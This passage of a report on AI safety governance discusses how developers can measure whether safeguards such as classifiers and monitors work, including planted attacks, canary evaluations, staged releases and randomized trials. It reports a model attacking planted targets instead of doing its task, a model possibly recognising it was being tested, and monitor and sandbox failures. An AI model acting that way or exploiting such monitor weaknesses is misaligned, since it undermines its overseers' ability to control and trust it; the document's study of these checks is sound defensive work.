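The laboratory would then release the model. If it counts only the classifier, the expected loss is 9, which is above its limit of 8. It then has to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or find evidence that the steering vector works. If the limit were 9.5, the laboratory could release the model with both safeguards on, and the steering vector would be extra protection that the decision didn't rely on.

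Under this rule, if a company would withhold a model without an unproven safeguard, adding the safeguard could not change that decision. The rule wouldn't prevent every kind of false reassurance. Engineers who know the steering vector is on may give an agent more freedom, regardless of what the safety case allows.

The laboratory should also count a safeguard as protection only against the kinds of attackers for which it has evidence. For example, it might count unlearning as protection against people who type questions into a chat window, but not against someone who has the weights. It should ignore the hoped-for benefit of an untested steering vector but account for the chance that the vector makes the model more gullible or interferes with another safeguard.

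### Would companies stop using unproven safeguards?

One objection to leaving unmeasured safeguards out of release decisions is that companies would gain less from adopting them. A company might not pay for something as costly as OpenAI's new monitoring if it didn't bring the next release closer. People would be less safe if the company dropped a safeguard that had a 30% chance of halving the risk.

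At present, a company that already relies on an untested safeguard has little reason to test it, because a bad result would weaken its argument for release. If the company could count a safeguard in that argument only after testing it, a good result would be worth money, so the company would have a reason to test any safeguard it could learn to measure. It would often have to deploy the safeguard to do so.

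The reply doesn't work when nobody knows how to test a safeguard. A company that cared only about release dates would drop such a safeguard, or move its staff to ones that are easier to measure. That would be bad if, for example, the company neglected work on scheming because jailbreaks are easier to count. Regulators could require some cheap safeguards regardless of what they add to a safety case, much as building codes require smoke alarms without proof from each owner that the alarm will save someone.

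Another option is to let a company count a safeguard provisionally while it gathers evidence. Accelerated approval for drugs works like this. Drug companies were often late with the trials they had promised, which suggests that a safeguard's provisional status should end automatically on a fixed date. No AI company has publicly adopted the full rule, so there is no evidence of how companies would respond. The objection seems strongest for safeguards that are both expensive and impossible to measure, but a company should hesitate over those anyway.

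Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a member of another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. This is a stronger check than a committee whose advice the leaders can ignore, but everyone involved works for OpenAI. In November 2026, the company proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards at successive levels of capability. The proposal doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to pass the monitoring check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

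### Testing with and without the safeguard

The simplest evidence comes from testing the same model with its safeguards off and then on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both results, because either can mislead when it stands alone. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be full of dangerous knowledge. A model that answers them all may know nothing useful. The two results together suggest different decisions:

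| | Refuses reliably with safeguards on | Often complies with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability with safeguards off** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous ability with safeguards off** | May be safe on the company's own servers, if it keeps the weights private | Not safe to release |

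Bowen and colleagues looked at company reports in early 2025 and found few that compared test results with and without safeguards. Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic had reported tests of a version of Claude that seldom refused, but not of the finished product. OpenAI gave both results for its o1 model. The second draft of the European Code would have made the comparison compulsory by asking for a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations".

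In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rejected the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". If testers ask virology questions of a model that refuses to discuss virology, it will score close to zero, but this only shows what happens to people who ask plainly. Bowen and colleagues also accept that results with safeguards on give only a minimum for the harm an attacker could do. Testing with safeguards on can meet OpenAI's objection if it includes skilled people trying to get past them. The developer would then report what the model can do without safeguards, how much of that ability the attackers recovered, and how many hours it took them.

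Evidence for a safeguard also has to compare the same model with and without it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. To find out what a new classifier adds, OpenAI would have to run the same attacks on Astra with the classifier on and off.

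### Planting problems with known answers

Once a safeguard is in use, a company can count the attacks it catches but not the ones it misses. It can get round this by planting some attacks itself. Suppose staff slip 300 realistic attacks into a month's traffic without telling the monitoring team, and the monitors catch 285, or 95%. If the monitors also caught 19 real attacks that month, the best estimate of the true number is:

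19 / 0.95 = 20

The estimate that the monitors missed only one real attack assumes that real attacks are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the monitors caught only half of the real attacks, there were 38, and they missed 19. The planted attacks should therefore come from people who know how the monitors work and are trying to beat them. For AI agents, OpenAI suggests going further by having red-teamers train a model to be as hostile as they like, then checking that the monitors detect it.

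In the same document, OpenAI describes "canary evaluations", in which testers give a model a simpler, weaker version of a security control. A model that cannot beat the weak version is unlikely to beat the real one. If it does, the company learns that its safety margin is shrinking before the real control fails. Few other tests can give advance warning about a sandbox, but this one depends on the model trying its best.

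Companies can also test whether a model misbehaves when given an opportunity. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking exercise involved in the incident and added targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

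These methods resemble fire drills. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework because it considered continuous red-teaming more durable. But red-teamers look for ways past a safeguard, and may not find a faulty response such as the automatic shutdown that failed in September 2026.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also limit the damage from a bad safeguard by giving access to a few people first. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins with a small group under close monitoring, moves to verified business customers and researchers, and ends with the public. OpenAI used stages only for Astra's riskiest abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model broadly on September 3 but offered advanced hacking work first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

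The early stages of a release are a good test of how much a safeguard disrupts customers' work, because a thousand customers will soon complain if a classifier blocks them. OpenAI, for example, warned Astra's users to expect interruptions that it planned to reduce. But the company learns little about attackers at this point, because it picked these customers for being trustworthy. If one member of the public in 10,000 would misuse the model, a random thousand people would include 0.1 attackers on average, and a vetted thousand presumably fewer. By the 3/n rule, a first stage without incidents would only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of misuse, and only for people like those already admitted. So a company should hire people to attack the model from ordinary accounts during the early stages, and should not expand access just because a month passes without incidents.

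Comparing one stage with the next is also unreliable. Misuse might fall after a company adds a classifier because the classifier works, or because a competitor released a model that attackers prefer. To tell which, the company needs to compare two groups over the same period, one with the classifier and one without.

### A new classifier for half of the accounts

Suppose a company already has refusal training and one classifier, and wants to know whether a second classifier reduces serious help with cyberattacks. It could proceed as follows.

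To test a new classifier, a developer first decides what to count. This might be the number of accounts in which the model gave someone substantial help with a real attack during one month. Trained reviewers decide whether a case qualifies, without knowing whether the account had the classifier. They can't read every conversation, so a monitor selects the most suspicious 1% of the accounts with the classifier and of those without it for them to review.

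The monitor that flags attacks for reviewers must work differently from the new classifier. If the two share a weakness, attacks that exploit it will get past both and never reach the reviewers. The company will then record almost no successful attacks among the protected accounts and wrongly conclude that the classifier works very well.

Next, a computer assigns accounts to the two groups at random, as in the RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments. All the accounts that belong to one person or organisation should go into the same group. The company then needs to know how many accounts to include. If p₁ is the rate of misuse without the new classifier and p₂ the rate with it, the number for each group is about:

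n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If one account in 10,000 gets serious help each month without the classifier, and the classifier halves that rate, then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

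The company needs about 940,000 accounts in total. It should expect about 47 cases of misuse in the group without the classifier and 23 or 24 in the group with it. A large company could run a trial of this size in a month. If the reviewers find only half of the cases in each group, the trial will need twice as many accounts.

Before it starts, the company writes down what result would count as success, when it will stop, and what it will do in each case. For example, it might extend the classifier to everyone if misuse is clearly lower and it blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, and drop it otherwise. Without such a plan, the company could look at several outcomes and report the best. If it checked ten unrelated outcomes and the classifier did nothing, the chance that at least one would look statistically convincing is:

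1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

OpenAI's announcement on Astra gave test results but not its thresholds, so outside readers couldn't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably above the company's standard or the standard had been set after the test.

Even a well-run trial can overestimate the benefit, because attackers can open new accounts. Suppose the classifier stops half of all attacks, and each attacker it stops tries once more with a new account that is assigned to either group at random. Successful attacks will still be half as common in the protected group as in the other group, which suggests that the classifier would halve them. But if the company then applies the classifier to everyone, half of the attackers will succeed the first time and another quarter will succeed the second time, so successful attacks will fall by only a quarter. Identity checks would reduce this problem.

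### Why the rarest harms stay out of reach

The number of accounts a trial needs rises as the harm gets rarer and as the safeguard gets weaker. These are approximate numbers for each group:

| Rate of harm without the safeguard | Safeguard removes 90% | Safeguard removes 50% | Safeguard removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,050 | 4,700 | 148,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106,000 | 470,000 | 14.9 million |
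| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.6 million | 47 million | 1.49 billion |

To detect a 50% drop in a harm that occurs once in 100 million accounts, the company would need about 9.4 billion accounts, which is more than the number of people alive.

Running the trial for longer doesn't remove the difficulty. For a rare harm and a safeguard that halves it, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₁, so about 47 cases of the harm have to occur in the comparison group, whatever its rate. A company could tolerate 47 cases of minor fraud to test a safeguard, but directly measuring whether a safeguard halves the rate of AI-assisted pandemics would require about 47 pandemics in the comparison group.

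Companies can count events that precede an attack and happen more often, such as serious attempts to get help with a pathogen. Counting these events makes a trial possible, but the count is a surrogate endpoint, because most people who make such attempts could not carry out an attack. A safety case for the rarest harms will therefore always need an argument about how attackers behave, as well as data.

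### What a company owes the comparison group

In the classifier example, if the classifier works, there will be about 24 cases of misuse among the accounts without it that it would have prevented. The victims will mostly be outsiders, such as people whose employer gets hacked. These outsiders never agreed to the trial, and asking the account holders for consent wouldn't help them.

Doctors may randomly withhold a treatment when they are really unsure whether it helps. A company should be just as unsure about a new safeguard before randomly withholding it. It should also keep all its established safeguards in place for both groups and stop the trial early if a clear difference appears. When a single case could kill thousands of people, being unsure isn't enough to justify a trial. A company that believes a safeguard has even a modest chance of preventing such a case, with few drawbacks, should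 give it to everyone and look for evidence in other ways.

One alternative is to give every account one of two safeguards and compare the results. This shows which safeguard is better but not whether either works, since two useless classifiers would perform equally. It also takes a much larger trial, because the difference between two safeguards is smaller than the difference between one and none. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 accounts, comparing a classifier that removes 50% of it with one that removes 60% takes about seven million accounts per group, while comparing the first classifier with no classifier takes about 470,000.

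A company can also make the unprotected group smaller, but the benefit is limited. With nine protected accounts for every unprotected one, the trial would still need about 330,000 unprotected accounts and about three million protected ones. The number of preventable cases would fall from 24 to 17.

Running the new safeguard without letting it act is often a better choice. OpenAI did something like this in its simulated tests of Astra, where it ran the safeguards in "observation-only mode" to see what the model would do. With real customers, a company could let the old classifier keep blocking requests while the new one only records what it would have blocked. Reviewers could then check those records to learn how many attacks the new classifier would catch that the old one misses, and how many harmless requests it would block. No one would lose existing protection in the meantime. This works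 for a few days or weeks while the company prepares the launch. It can't show how attackers will adapt, since they have no reason to change their methods in response to the new classifier until it starts blocking them.

If a company can't give a safeguard to everyone at once, it can choose the order at random. The accounts still waiting then serve as the comparison group, and nobody waits longer because of the trial.

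### Expiry dates and withdrawal

Evidence about a safeguard gets weaker as attackers learn and models change, so a company should give that evidence an expiry date. After that date, the company may no longer count the safeguard unless it has repeated the tests. The company then has to show that the safeguard still works, whereas without a date critics would have to show that it has stopped working.

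European rules come fairly close to this. OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a company can do this without retesting anything. Six months may also be far too long for some safeguards, since OpenAI's rebuilt sandbox controls failed within five weeks in 2026.

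Some events should make the evidence expire early. A safety case might lapse when the company releases a stronger model, when someone publishes a jailbreak that the company can't fix within a week, or when a monitor misses too many planted attacks. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised only to check the information and review its safeguards if they seemed not to be working. Under its firmer September 2026 guidelines, 卜 reports, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected training runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw.

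A company also has to be clear about whether it will withdraw a safeguard or only stop relying on it. If researchers break a classifier, the company should usually keep it running, because it may still stop less skilled attackers, but should stop counting it as protection against skilled ones and recalculate the risk. If the risk is now above the limit, the company has to restrict the model until it has a replacement, for example by limiting the dangerous abilities to verified users. It should remove the safeguard only if the safeguard does harm, or if it is expensive and has still produced no evidence by its expiry date.
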